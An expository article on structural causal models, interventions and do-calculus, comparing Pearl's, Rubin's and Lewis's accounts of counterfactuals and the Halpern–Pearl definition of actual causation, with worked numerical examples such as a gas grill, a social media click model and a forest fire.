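# Structural causal models and do-calculus, and their use in analysing incentives and interventions in AI systems

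## What is a structural causal model, and what does it mean to intervene on one?

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of how the parts of a system determine one another's values. It consists of an equation for each variable and a probability distribution over whatever the equations leave unexplained. Its main use is to work out what would happen if someone changed the system, as opposed to what will happen if everyone leaves it alone. Epidemiologists use SCMs to ask whether a treatment works, and economists use them to ask what a tax would do. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed many of the methods for reasoning with them, including the do-calculus, a set of three rules for deriving the effect of an intervention from data collected without intervening. AI safety researchers use the same mathematics to work out what a system has an incentive to observe or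 influence, and to interpret experiments on the inside of neural networks.

### Equations and arrows

A gas grill, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses to introduce structural equations, needs only three of them:

- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the gas connection, the igniter and the meat are each 0 or 1. The cook sets these four variables from outside the model, so they are *exogenous*. The equations determine the gas level, the flame and the state of the meat, so these are *endogenous*. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and meat cooked to 3 (well done).

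The equals sign in these equations works in one direction only. The last equation can be solved algebraically for the flame, but cooking meat does not light the grill. Pearl (2011), in *The Causal Foundations of Structural Equation Modeling*, suggests replacing the equals sign with :=, the assignment symbol used in programming, or drawing arrows beside the equations, so that readers don't mistake them for ordinary algebra.

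In general an SCM has four ingredients: a set of exogenous variables U, a set of endogenous variables V, a function for each endogenous variable, and a probability distribution P(U) over the exogenous ones. Each equation has the form

V_i = f_i(PA_i, U_i),

where PA_i, the *parents* of V_i, are the endogenous variables on which it directly depends, and U_i stands for every cause of V_i that the modeller left out. The functions themselves involve no chance. All the randomness enters through U, and if the equations contain no loops, a value for every exogenous variable fixes the value of everything else. The distribution over U therefore yields a distribution over V, and this second distribution is what an observer of the system can hope to estimate.

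Some writers use the term SCM only when the exogenous variables are independent of one another, while others drop that condition. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, find both definitions in the same book by Pearl. The broader definition is safer because independence is a claim about the world, and it fails whenever two variables share a cause that the model omits.

The *causal graph* of a model has an arrow into each variable from every endogenous variable in that variable's equation. Exogenous variables appear when they are of interest in themselves, as the cook's four settings are. A double-headed arrow between two variables marks an omitted common cause. The graph contains less information than the equations. For example, it shows that the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, but not that the two are multiplied. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption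 than an arrow, because it sets the direct effect to exactly zero. An arrow, as Pearl stresses, assumes only that there may be an effect, which could be tiny.

### Replacing an equation

Suppose someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so that the flame burns low whatever the gas level. To represent this, we replace the equation for the flame with flame = 1 and leave the other two equations unchanged. Solving the new system gives a gas level of 3, as before, a flame of 1, and meat cooked to 1, which is rare.

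That replacement is an *intervention*. Pearl writes it as do(X=x), which means replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving every other equation alone. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it, so intervening on the flame can affect the meat but not the knob. By contrast, a cook who notices a low flame on an ordinary evening has good reason to think that the knob is low too.

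The probability of an outcome after an intervention, P(Y=y | do(X=x)), is defined as the probability of Y=y in the altered model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly calls this notation misleading, because it looks like an ordinary conditional probability, but do(X=x) is not an event in the original distribution. One way to represent the intervention as an event, used in the encyclopedia's *The do-calculus*, is to give each variable X an extra exogenous parent that acts as a switch. The switch is normally "off", and X then depends on its usual causes. At any other setting, X takes the switch's value, regardless of those causes.

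All of this assumes that one can change the mechanism behind one variable without disturbing the mechanisms behind the rest. Economists call this assumption *autonomy*, and it can fail. For example, Wang and colleagues mention treatments that change how patients report their symptoms, so the old equation for the outcome no longer holds once doctors start assigning the treatment.

A *soft intervention* replaces the equation for X with another function, rather than setting X to a constant. For example, a study might give parolees regular cash payments to see whether more money leads to fewer new offences. Their income then includes the payment but still depends on savings, work and help from family. Some sources, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, use the term only for changes that, like this one, leave all the old arrows in place. The wider definition also allows a new function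 that ignores some of X's old parents.

### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph restricts which variables can be correlated, and one can read off the restrictions by looking at three patterns of arrows.

- **Chain**, A → B → C. The knob affects the flame by way of the gas level, and someone who already knows the gas level learns nothing more about the flame from the knob.
- **Fork**, A ← B → C. A potassium deficiency makes a woman eat bananas and also gives her migraines, so bananas and migraines go together although neither causes the other. Among days on which she is deficient, the link vanishes.
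- **Collider**, A → B ← C. The knob and the gas connection have nothing to do with each other, but if the knob is up and no gas flows, the bottle must be disconnected.

*Conditioning* on a variable means looking only at cases where it has a known value. Conditioning on the middle variable removes the connection between the other two in a chain or a fork, but creates one in a collider.

*D-separation* (the d stands for "directional") extends these patterns to graphs of any size. Take two variables and list every path between them, following arrows in either direction. A set S of variables blocks a path if at least one of two things is true of it:

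1. the path runs through the middle of a chain or a fork, and that middle variable is in S;
2. the path runs through a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in S.

If S blocks every path, it d-separates the two variables. They are then independent given S, whatever the functions are, provided that the graph has no loops and the exogenous variables are independent of each other.

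The grill illustrates both clauses. Suppose the cook's four settings vary independently from day to day. The only path between the knob and the igniter is knob → gas level → flame ← igniter. When S is empty, the collider at the flame blocks this path, so the knob and the igniter are independent. Adding the state of the meat to S opens the path, because the meat is downstream of the flame. On days when the meat comes out raw, a knob turned to high makes it more likely that nobody pressed the igniter. Adding the gas level to S as well blocks the path again, because the gas level is the middle of a chain.

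If S d-separates two variables, they are independent given S, but the converse can fail. Two variables that S does not d-separate may still be independent given S if effects along different paths cancel. Tutoring might raise a student's score by 0.2 through extra study and lower it by 0.2 through lost sleep, so the data would show no relation between tutoring and scores. Researchers who infer graphs from data usually assume *faithfulness*, meaning that no such cancellation occurs. Exact cancellation is extremely unlikely when parameters are chosen at random, but Wang and colleagues caution that distributions that satisfy faithfulness can lie arbitrarily close to ones that violate it. With a finite sample, a near-violation is nearly as bad as an exact one.

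The chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C imply the same independence, that of A and C given B, so no test of independence on passively gathered data can tell them apart. Intervening on A can distinguish them, because setting A may change C in the chain but cannot change it in the fork.

### Seeing a post and setting it

A small model of a social media feed shows how far observation and intervention can differ. Let Z be 1 if a user is engaged, X be 1 if the platform shows the user a certain post instead of an alternative post, and Y be 1 if the user clicks; each is 0 otherwise. Half of all users are engaged. The platform shows the post to 80% of engaged users and 20% of unengaged users. Engaged users click with probability 0.7 if they see the post and 0.6 if they see the alternative. For unengaged users, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2.

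These equations produce exactly those numbers, if U_Z is a fair coin and U_X and U_Y are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1:

- Z = U_Z
- X = 1 if U_X < 0.2 + 0.6Z, and 0 otherwise
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.2 + 0.1X + 0.4Z, and 0 otherwise

The graph has three arrows: Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Engagement is a *confounder*, a common cause of the post and the click, so the two would be correlated even if the post had no effect on the click.

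An analyst uses the platform's logs to compare users who saw the post with users who saw the alternative. The analyst needs to know the make-up of each group to do the calculation.

- The share of users who see the post is P(X=1) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.
- Among them, the engaged share is P(Z=1 | X=1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.8.
- Among the others it is P(Z=1 | X=0) = (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.2.
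- So P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.
- And P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28.

Seeing X=1 rather than X=0 raises the click rate by 0.34.

Now suppose the platform shows the post to everyone. This replaces the equation for X with X = 1 and removes the arrow from Z to X. The equation for Z doesn't change, so half of the audience is engaged.

- P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50.
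- P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40.

Setting the post raises the click rate by only 0.10. Both calculations use the same click probabilities for each type of user and differ only in the weights, which are 0.8 and 0.2 when the analyst sorts users by what they saw, and 0.5 and 0.5 when the platform decides what they see. The extra 0.24 in the logs comes from engagement. Engaged users' click probability is 0.4 higher, and their share is 0.6 higher among users who saw the post, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Reading the logs as a measure of the post's effect would overstate it more than threefold.

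A randomised experiment removes the surplus. If a coin flip decides who gets the post, the new equation for X does not include Z, half the users in each group are engaged, and the click rates in the logs are 0.50 with the post and 0.40 without it. Suppose instead that the platform changes its recommendation rule to show the post to 90% of engaged users and 50% of the others. This soft intervention keeps the arrow from Z to X, so the comparison is still badly confounded. The overall click rate rises from 0.45 to 0.47, and the click rates in the new logs are about 0.56 with the post and 0.27 without it.

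None of the association in the banana example is causal, unlike in the click model, where part of it is. With the probabilities that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns, the woman has a migraine on about 65% of the days when she eats a banana and on 12% of the days when she does not. If an intervention determined whether she ate one, she would have a migraine on 26% of days either way.

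### Linear models and the early history

Social scientists have worked with a restricted version of these models for decades, under the name of *structural equation models*. In the traditional form every function is a weighted sum, as in

y = βx + u_Y,

where x might be the severity of a disease and y that of a symptom. The coefficient β is then the causal effect: raise x by one unit, by whatever means, and y goes up by β. Effects along a path multiply, and separate paths add. In an example of Pearl's, a unit of tutoring raises an exam score by 0.7 directly and lengthens study time by 0.5, and a unit of study time is worth 0.4 points, so the total effect of tutoring is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.9. A general SCM drops the weighted sums and allows any function at all. The grill needs that freedom, because no single coefficient can express the effect of the knob, which is nothing when the igniter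 is off.

The linear equation looks like a regression, the standard statistical method for fitting a line to data, and this resemblance has caused much confusion. A regression's error term is uncorrelated with x by construction. In the structural equation, u_Y stands for omitted causes, such as genes or income, which may be correlated with x. When they are, the fitted slope is β + Cov(x, u_Y)/Var(x) rather than β. The second term is the linear counterpart of the surplus 0.24 in the click example.

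The geneticist Sewall Wright devised the first version of the method, path analysis, and set it out in a 1921 paper. According to *An overview of structural equation modeling*, he was dissatisfied with partial correlations because they fell far short of a causal explanation, and he drew the first path diagrams to split a correlation into direct effects, indirect effects and common causes. The method combined measured correlations with what the researcher already knew, or was willing to suppose, about the causal relations. Wright did not claim that correlations alone could reveal causes. *Wright’s path analysis* points out that correlation coefficients are essential to the technique, so Wright depended on the inventors of correlation, Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, even though some accounts say they drove causation out of statistics.

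The way SCMs interpret equations comes from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. In 1943 he showed that when two variables each depend on the other, the coefficient in such an equation is not a regression slope. He argued that its meaning becomes clear if one considers "not a problem of passive predictions, but a problem of government planning". Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, takes this to be the origin of the modern idea that each equation describes a hypothetical experiment, in which someone controls the variables on the right and observes the one on the left. To model a government that adjusts its spending to hold national income at a chosen level, Haavelmo changed the equation for income and kept those for consumption and private investment. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold turned this into "wiping out" the equation altogether, and in the 1990s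 Pearl and others turned it into wiping out arrows, which became the do-operator. James Robins already had a notation for the same operation in 1986, according to Wang and colleagues, who include Robins himself.

In 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth were still arguing over whether a structural coefficient has any meaning, and each quoted Haavelmo against the other. Pearl thinks both had a point, because the coefficient has a plain meaning as the result of an experiment but none as a property of the joint distribution.

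### Three kinds of question

The click model can answer three kinds of question, which Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie call the rungs of a "ladder of causation". The first rung, *seeing*, includes asking how often users click when they have seen the post. The second, *doing*, includes asking how often users would click if the platform showed the post to everyone. The third, *imagining otherwise*, includes asking whether a particular user who saw the alternative and did not click would have clicked if the platform had shown her the post. Answers to questions on the lower rungs do not in general settle questions on the higher ones.

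The first two kinds of question have different answers, 0.34 and 0.10. The difference between the second and third is less obvious, and Wang and colleagues borrow an example to show it. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin toss. You say heads and lose. As a policy, saying heads is no better or worse than saying tails, so the effect of the choice is zero. But given that you said heads and lost, you would have won $10,000 by saying tails. The third kind of question concerns one particular case, with whatever has already happened in it held fixed. Answering it requires the value the outcome would have taken for that same individual, which statisticians call a *potential outcome*.

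## Are counterfactual accounts of causation and structural equations equivalent?

Philosophers and statisticians studied counterfactuals, or statements about what would have happened, before Pearl derived them from equations. The philosopher David Lewis explained them in terms of possible worlds, and the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin treated them as data that nobody can collect in full. In his book *Causality*, Pearl claims that Rubin's framework and his own are equivalent, so that "a theorem in one is a theorem in the other". He and David Galles made a similar claim about Lewis's theory in 1998. Both claims are nearly true, but each needs conditions that Pearl did not spell out.

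### Closest worlds and potential outcomes

A counterfactual has the form "if A were the case, C would be the case". The "if" of elementary logic can't express this, because it makes "if A then C" true whenever A is false. On a day when you ate breakfast, every claim about what would have happened if you had skipped it would count as true.

Lewis's 1973 theory compares possible worlds by their similarity to the actual one. The counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" is true if some world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not. It is also trivially true if there are no worlds where A holds. Suppose you used a coaster and your glass left no ring on the table. On Lewis's theory, the glass would have left a ring without the coaster, because the nearest world without the coaster has a ring in it. As Markus explains in *Electronic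 Supplementary Material to Accompany Causal Effects and Counterfactual Conditionals*, a world with no coaster and no ring resembles ours in having an unmarked table, but in that world a wet glass fails to mark a table that wet glasses generally mark. Lewis counts such a departure from the general pattern as a large difference.

Lewis wanted to define causation through counterfactuals. He avoided causal notions when he ranked worlds because using them would have made his definition circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the basic idea is that claims about causes mean something like "if event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred".

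Rubin's framework begins with an experiment that has *units*, such as patients, and at least two treatments. Each unit has one potential outcome for each treatment. In a drug trial, Y_i(1) is the outcome unit i would have with the drug, and Y_i(0) is the outcome it would have without it. The drug's effect on that unit is the difference between the two. A researcher can observe only one of these outcomes and can't observe the other later, because the same patient next week counts as a new unit. Causal inference therefore becomes a problem of missing data. Random assignment helps because it makes the treatment independent of the potential outcomes, so each group's average outcome estimates what the average would be if every unit had that treatment.

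The notation Y_i(1) makes sense only under what Rubin calls the *stable unit treatment value assumption*. It requires that a unit's outcome not depend on which treatments other units get, and that each treatment have a single version, or at least that all its versions have the same effect. A batch of pills with uneven doses would violate the second condition.

### Solving for a counterfactual

An SCM's equations determine its potential outcomes. Pearl defines Y_x(u) as the solution for Y in the model altered by do(X=x), when the exogenous variables have the values u. These values correspond to a unit in Rubin's framework.

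Evaluating a counterfactual takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. Suppose that Y = 2X + U, and that in one case X was 1 and Y was 5. What would Y have been if X had been 2?

1. Infer the exogenous value. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U must be 3.
2. Intervene. Replace the equation for X with X = 2.
3. Recompute. Y = 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

U has the same value in the imagined case as in the real one because it represents everything about this case that changing X would not affect.

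Often the evidence doesn't determine the exogenous values, so the first step yields a probability distribution over them. In the social media model, for example, a user saw the alternative post and did not click, and we want to know whether she would have clicked if the platform had shown her the post instead.

- Engaged users who saw the alternative and did not click make up 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04 of all users. Unengaged ones make up 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32.
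- The post raises the threshold for a click by 0.1, so it changes the outcome only for users whose U_Y lies in that extra band. These are 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 of all users (engaged) and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04 (unengaged).
- The probability is therefore (0.01 + 0.04) / (0.04 + 0.32), or about 0.14.

By contrast, half of all users would click if the platform showed everyone the post. This user is less likely to click, partly because she is probably unengaged and partly because she has already failed to click once. The calculation relies on the exact equation for Y, in which the same U_Y determines whether she clicks, whichever post she sees.

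### Three rules for counterfactuals

Galles and Pearl identified three properties of potential outcomes in SCMs. Each allows for a background intervention (w in the first, x in the other two), which may be empty.

- **Effectiveness:** X_xw(u) = x. Setting X to x makes X equal x, whatever else one sets.
- **Composition:** if W_x(u) = w, then Y_xw(u) = Y_x(u). Forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.
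- **Reversibility:** if Y_xw(u) = y and W_xy(u) = w, then Y_x(u) = y. If setting W to w would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make W equal w, then Y equals y when one sets neither.

Composition with no background intervention is the principle of *consistency*. It implies that if a patient took the drug and recovered, she would also have recovered had a doctor made her take it. Without some such principle, researchers could infer nothing about potential outcomes from the outcomes they observe.

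Reversibility is less intuitive, and it is needed as a separate axiom only in models with loops, because in models without loops it follows from the other axioms. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern gave an example in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000), with the equations X = Y and Y = −X and the possible values −1, 0 and 1. Setting X to 0 makes Y equal 0, and setting Y to 0 makes X equal 0. Reversibility then requires Y to be 0 when nobody intervenes, which it is, since the only solution to the two equations is X = Y = 0.

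Galles and Pearl reported that the rules of composition and effectiveness are *sound and complete* for acyclic models. Soundness means that every statement derivable from the rules is true in all such models, and completeness means that every statement true in all such models is derivable from the rules. Complete rules make theories much easier to compare, because two theories with the same complete rules have the same theorems.

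Halpern found that their result was correct but narrower than it looked. Their proof assumed a fixed causal ordering of the variables, with extra axioms stating that no variable influences an earlier one. Their language also had "and" but not "or" or "not", so it could not express some of their own axioms, such as the one that every variable takes some value from its range. Halpern added the missing connectives and proved completeness for all acyclic models, whatever their ordering. His proof needs an axiom that rules out loops: if X_0 affects X_1, X_1 affects X_2, and so on up to X_k, then X_k does not affect X_0. The axiom has to cover chains of every length, because three variables can influence one another in a ring even when no two of them influence each other both ways. If reversibility replaces this axiom, the rules are complete for the wider class of models in which every intervention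 leaves exactly one solution, including some models with loops.

### Which Rubin models have equations behind them?

Rubin's framework has no equations from which these rules would follow, so a Rubin model might break them. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, worked out when that happens. They treat a Rubin model as a table with one row for each unit, one column for each potential outcome and a probability for each row. The table need not have a column for every conceivable intervention. An SCM *represents* the table if it gives the same joint distribution over the table's potential outcomes as the table does.

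Under the paper's assumption of effectiveness, some SCM represents a Rubin model if and only if all the missing columns can be added so that the completed table satisfies composition and reversibility (Proposition 1).

Their example of a model that fails has one unit and two variables, and aspirin can supply a story for it. A patient has taken aspirin and has a headache. If a doctor made her take aspirin, she would have no headache. If someone took away the headache, she would still have taken aspirin. In symbols, with X for aspirin and Y for the headache,

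X = 1, Y = 1, Y_{X=1} = 0, X_{Y=0} = 1.

This breaks composition, because forcing her to do what she did anyway changes the outcome. It also breaks reversibility, because if she were made to take aspirin she would have no headache, and if she were made to have no headache she would have taken aspirin, yet she has a headache. No SCM with only these two variables can represent such a patient.

Her case makes sense, however, if "aspirin" covers two doses. She took 300 mg, which was too little, and the doctor would give her 600 mg. A model with separate values for the two doses obeys both rules. Ibeling and Icard prove that every Rubin model is an abstraction of a representable one, meaning that it can be produced by merging variables or values in the representable model, so every failure is of this kind. The second half of Rubin's stability assumption excludes her case because it bans versions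 of a treatment that have different effects.

The theorem is weaker than the aspirin example makes it seem. Its proof builds the finer model by giving each variable a separate copy for every intervention in the table. This always works mathematically, but unlike doses, the copies may not correspond to anything in the world.

A Rubin model can also fail the condition without visibly breaking any rule, and Ibeling and Icard show that this affects a well-known result about trials in which some patients ignore their assignment. Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Rubin showed that a drug's average effect among *compliers*, the patients who take it if assigned to it and not otherwise, equals the effect of assignment on recovery divided by its effect on taking the drug. The two main assumptions are that nobody does the opposite of what they are assigned, and that assignment does not affect recovery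 once one fixes whether a patient takes the drug.

These assumptions are not enough for all Rubin models. In the following case, one of a family of counterexamples in the paper, every patient complies.

| Share of patients | Recovery when one sets both assignment and drug | Recovery when one sets the drug alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | only with the drug | only with the drug |
| 25% | never | only with the drug |
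| 25% | always | always |

In the trial, 75% of those assigned the drug recover, compared with 25% of the others. Assignment changes everyone's behaviour, so the formula divides the difference in recovery, 0.50, by 1 and gives an effect of 0.50. But setting the drug alone raises recovery from 25% to 100%, an effect of 0.75.

An SCM rules out the second row. If someone sets only the drug, the assignment still has some value. By composition, setting the assignment to that value would change nothing, and by the second assumption any other value would give the same result. The two columns must therefore agree. The contradiction appears only when one tries to add a column for what the assignment would be if someone set the drug. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin had built the agreement into their notation. Ibeling and Icard take this to suggest that much work in Rubin's framework tacitly assumes the SCM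 rules, which seems right.

### Closest worlds and altered equations

Galles and Pearl argued that for acyclic models, structural equations put no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's account. Halpern (2018), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, found that the argument fails as stated, although a version of its conclusion holds.

In Halpern's example of a forest fire, lightning struck, an arsonist dropped a match and the forest burned. If the wood was so wet that a fire needed both, then the closest world without the match has lightning but no fire. If either was enough, the closest world without the match has lightning and a fire. The structural equations specify whether the fire needed both causes, and so determine which world counts as closest. Halpern proves that for every acyclic SCM there is an ordering of worlds that makes the same counterfactuals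 true.

The reverse holds only for some orderings, because Lewis's theory allows closeness relations that no set of equations could generate. Suppose three variables are all 0 in the actual world, the next closest world is (1, 0, 0), the one after that is (1, 1, 1), and all others are further away. Setting the first variable to 1 leads to (1, 0, 0). Setting the first and second to 1 makes the third 1, and setting the first and third to 1 makes the second 1. Reversibility then requires the second variable to be 1 when only the first is set to 1, but in this ordering it is 0. Acyclic SCMs therefore restrict counterfactuals more than Lewis does. They match the orderings that Halpern calls recursive, in which one can list the variables so that setting a later one never changes an earlier one.

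The match breaks down for models with loops, even when every intervention has a unique solution. Imagine three lamps in a ring, wired so that each lights exactly when the lamp before it is on and the lamp after it is off. Left alone, all three stay dark. Switching on one lamp by hand gives these results:

- With lamp 1 on, lamp 2 is on and lamp 3 is off.
- With lamp 2 on, lamp 3 is on and lamp 1 is off.
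- With lamp 3 on, lamp 1 is on and lamp 2 is off.

No ordering of worlds makes all three true. Suppose lamp 1 is on in a closest world where at least one lamp is on. This is then also a closest world with lamp 1 on, so lamp 2 is on and lamp 3 is off. But because lamp 2 is on, it is also a closest world with lamp 2 on, so lamp 3 must be on, which is a contradiction. Starting from lamp 2 or lamp 3 leads to a similar contradiction.

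The proof depends on the phrase "at least one", which here means "lamp 1 or lamp 2 or lamp 3". An intervention sets particular variables to particular values, so do() has no obvious meaning for "lamp 1 or lamp 2 is on". Galles and Pearl therefore set aside one of Lewis's axioms, which concerns counterfactuals with "or" in the if-clause, as irrelevant to causal models. Halpern shows that this was their mistake. The three statements about the lamps have no "or" in their if-clauses, but proving that they conflict from the possible-worlds axioms requires an axiom that has one.

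It is unclear how much the lamp example matters in practice. Halpern knows of no interesting real situation that calls for a looped model with unique solutions, and suspects that such models are poor models of causality. Pressure and volume depend on each other, but a model that tracks them over time may well have no loop.

The language of causal models can also be extended to cover "or". In *Interventionist Counterfactuals*, Briggs (2012) counts "if A or B were the case, C would be" as true when C holds after an intervention that makes A true, after one that makes B true, and after one that makes both true. Lewis would count only the closest worlds where A or B holds. The extension has a drawback, which the forest fire can illustrate if we assume that fire needs both lightning and a match.

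Suppose that lightning struck and nobody dropped a match. If someone had dropped one, there would have been a fire. We can replace the antecedent "someone dropped a match" with the logically equivalent "someone dropped a match and lightning struck, or someone dropped a match and lightning did not strike". The new antecedent also requires an intervention that removes the lightning, and in this example a dropped match without lightning starts no fire. The counterfactual with the new antecedent is therefore false, although the original is true.

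*Modus ponens*, the inference from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", fails as well. Suppose there were both a match and lightning, and the forest burned. Setting the fire to 1 erases the equation that made it depend on the match, so it is true that if there were a fire, then if nobody had dropped a match, there would still be a fire. There was a fire, but it does not follow that there would have been one without the match. Briggs notes that such failures arise only when the then-clause is itself a conditional, but the extended logic still differs from all of Lewis's.

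### Do the same theorems make the same theory?

In *Causal effects and counterfactual conditionals*, the psychologist Keith Markus (2021) objects to how Pearl and his collaborators argue that Pearl's theory is equivalent to a rival one. They express Pearl's theory in the rival theory's notation and show that no content is lost. Markus argues that this shows only that Pearl's theory is equivalent to itself in another notation, and that the differences between the theories rule out any stronger conclusion.

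Some of these differences are matters of scope. For example, Lewis's account covers the conditional "if one stock plunges, they all will". A standard SCM applies its equations to one case at a time, so, as Markus points out, someone would have to decide whether one stock's value may enter another's equation before using an SCM to evaluate it. A deeper difference is that Lewis hoped to explain causation without using causal notions, whereas an SCM starts from equations that are already causal. Halpern's theorem can't remove that difference, since it concerns only which counterfactuals are true.

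The philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2022) replies in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks* that Markus's arguments fail for Rubin's and Pearl's frameworks, and that the difference between the two lies in pragmatic choices about how to build models.

Rubin's followers generally admit a potential outcome only for something that an experimenter could in principle assign, a restriction known by the slogan "no causation without manipulation". An SCM allows an intervention on every endogenous variable. Ibeling and Icard call this disagreement methodologically important but "theoretically inessential", because an SCM can represent a Rubin model by agreeing with it on the potential outcomes it includes. This answers the mathematical objection, but a follower of Rubin can still say that the SCM's additional potential outcomes, such as a patient's health had she been born twenty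 years earlier, don't refer to anything definite.

### Counterfactuals without interventions

All the comparisons so far assume that Pearl's counterfactuals involve interventions. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, argue that counterfactuals don't need them. People also wonder what would have happened if events had gone differently without an intervention. In an SCM, the actual and the imagined world share every exogenous value and every equation that the intervention leaves in place. Park and colleagues let the amount of sharing vary.

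A *counterfactual probability space* is a joint probability distribution over the outcomes of two or more worlds, which can range from being independent to fully determining each other. Adding a joint distribution for each possible intervention gives a *counterfactual causal space*, provided that intervening in one world doesn't change the probabilities of events in the others.

Their main example is a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. With the probabilities they assume, the student's chance of passing in the second world is

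- 0.03 / 0.17 ≈ 0.18 if events run again and nobody intervenes;
- 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20 if events run again and the student happens to attend;
- 0.04 / 0.17 ≈ 0.24 if someone forces the student to attend.

The usual three-step procedure addresses only the last of these.

Park and colleagues show how to build a counterfactual space from any SCM and from any potential-outcomes model, so their framework includes both. It also permits counterfactual probabilities that SCMs rule out. For example, a student who attended a class and passed can have a 0.39 / 0.43 ≈ 0.91 chance of passing if forced to attend, whereas consistency would require a probability of 1. This is reasonable if luck on the day can differ between the actual and counterfactual worlds.

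The drawback is that the modeller has to supply the joint probabilities, which in an SCM follow from the equations. Nobody observes two worlds at once, and Park and colleagues accept that one cannot check counterfactuals against reality without assumptions. Their framework makes the assumptions about sharing explicit but gives no guidance on which to choose.

### What is equivalent to what

Pearl's slogan is true of one class of Rubin models and false of Rubin models in general. In exact terms:

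- SCMs in which every intervention has a unique solution yield the same counterfactual distributions as Rubin models that include every potential outcome and satisfy effectiveness, composition and reversibility.
- A Rubin model that leaves out some potential outcomes has an SCM behind it if and only if one can extend it to a model of that kind.
- Acyclic SCMs and Lewis's recursive orderings have the same valid statements, in a language whose if-clauses only set variables to values, without "or" and without nested conditionals.
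- Between Lewis's orderings as a whole and the SCMs with unique solutions, loops included, there is no equivalence in either direction. Some orderings violate reversibility, and the three lamps fit no ordering.

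## Can structural equations say what caused a particular event?

In the social media model, showing the post to everyone raises the click rate by 0.10, so the post affects clicks in general. But we can't tell from this figure whether the post caused a particular user's click. That is a question of *actual causation*, the relation between single events that matters to courts and accident investigators. The general claim "smoking causes lung cancer" can be true even if the actual causation claim "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer" is false.

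### Where the but-for test fails

Lawyers often ask whether an outcome would have happened "but for" an earlier event. In an SCM, X=x is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if both happened and, with the exogenous variables held at their actual values, do(X=x') prevents the outcome for some other value x'.

The test works for Halpern's forest fire if the fire needed both the lightning and the arsonist's match, since removing either one prevents it. If either was enough, the equation is

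fire = max(lightning, match)

The fire still occurs without the lightning, since max(0, 1) = 1, and without the match, since max(1, 0) = 1. Neither event passes the test, so the fire seems to have no cause. Such cases are called *overdetermination*.

In *preemption*, one event brings about the outcome before a backup cause can. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock reaches it first.

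- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
- Billy hits = Billy throws × (1 − Suzy hits)
- bottle shatters = max(Suzy hits, Billy hits)

If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit the bottle and shattered it anyway. Her throw therefore fails the test, even though her rock broke the bottle.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. In this version X=x, where X may be one variable or several, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

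- **AC1.** X=x and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** There are other values x' for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that setting X to x' while holding W at its *actual* values prevents the outcome.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that some variables may be held fixed at their actual values. AC3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire.

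The earlier versions also allowed W to take values it never had, so they counted some things as causes that plainly hadn't contributed to the outcome. Under the 2005 version, if candidate A gets 17 votes, B gets 2 and C gets none, the two people who voted for B are causes of A's victory.

The values for the bottle are as follows.

| | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy hits | Billy hits | Bottle shatters |
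|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove Suzy's throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove Suzy's throw, hold "Billy hits" at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove Billy's throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row satisfies AC2, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because without it Suzy's rock still hits the bottle, no matter which facts we freeze.

Freezing the match at 1 doesn't make the lightning a cause of the fire by itself, because the forest still burns when we remove the lightning. Only setting both to 0 prevents the fire, so the cause is the pair (lightning = 1, match = 1), and each event is only part of a cause. Halpern remarks that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense. This result is a little awkward, but it distinguishes this fire from the one that needed both events, where each event is a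 cause by itself.

Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any one definition of actual causation is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) alone sets out twelve definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's.

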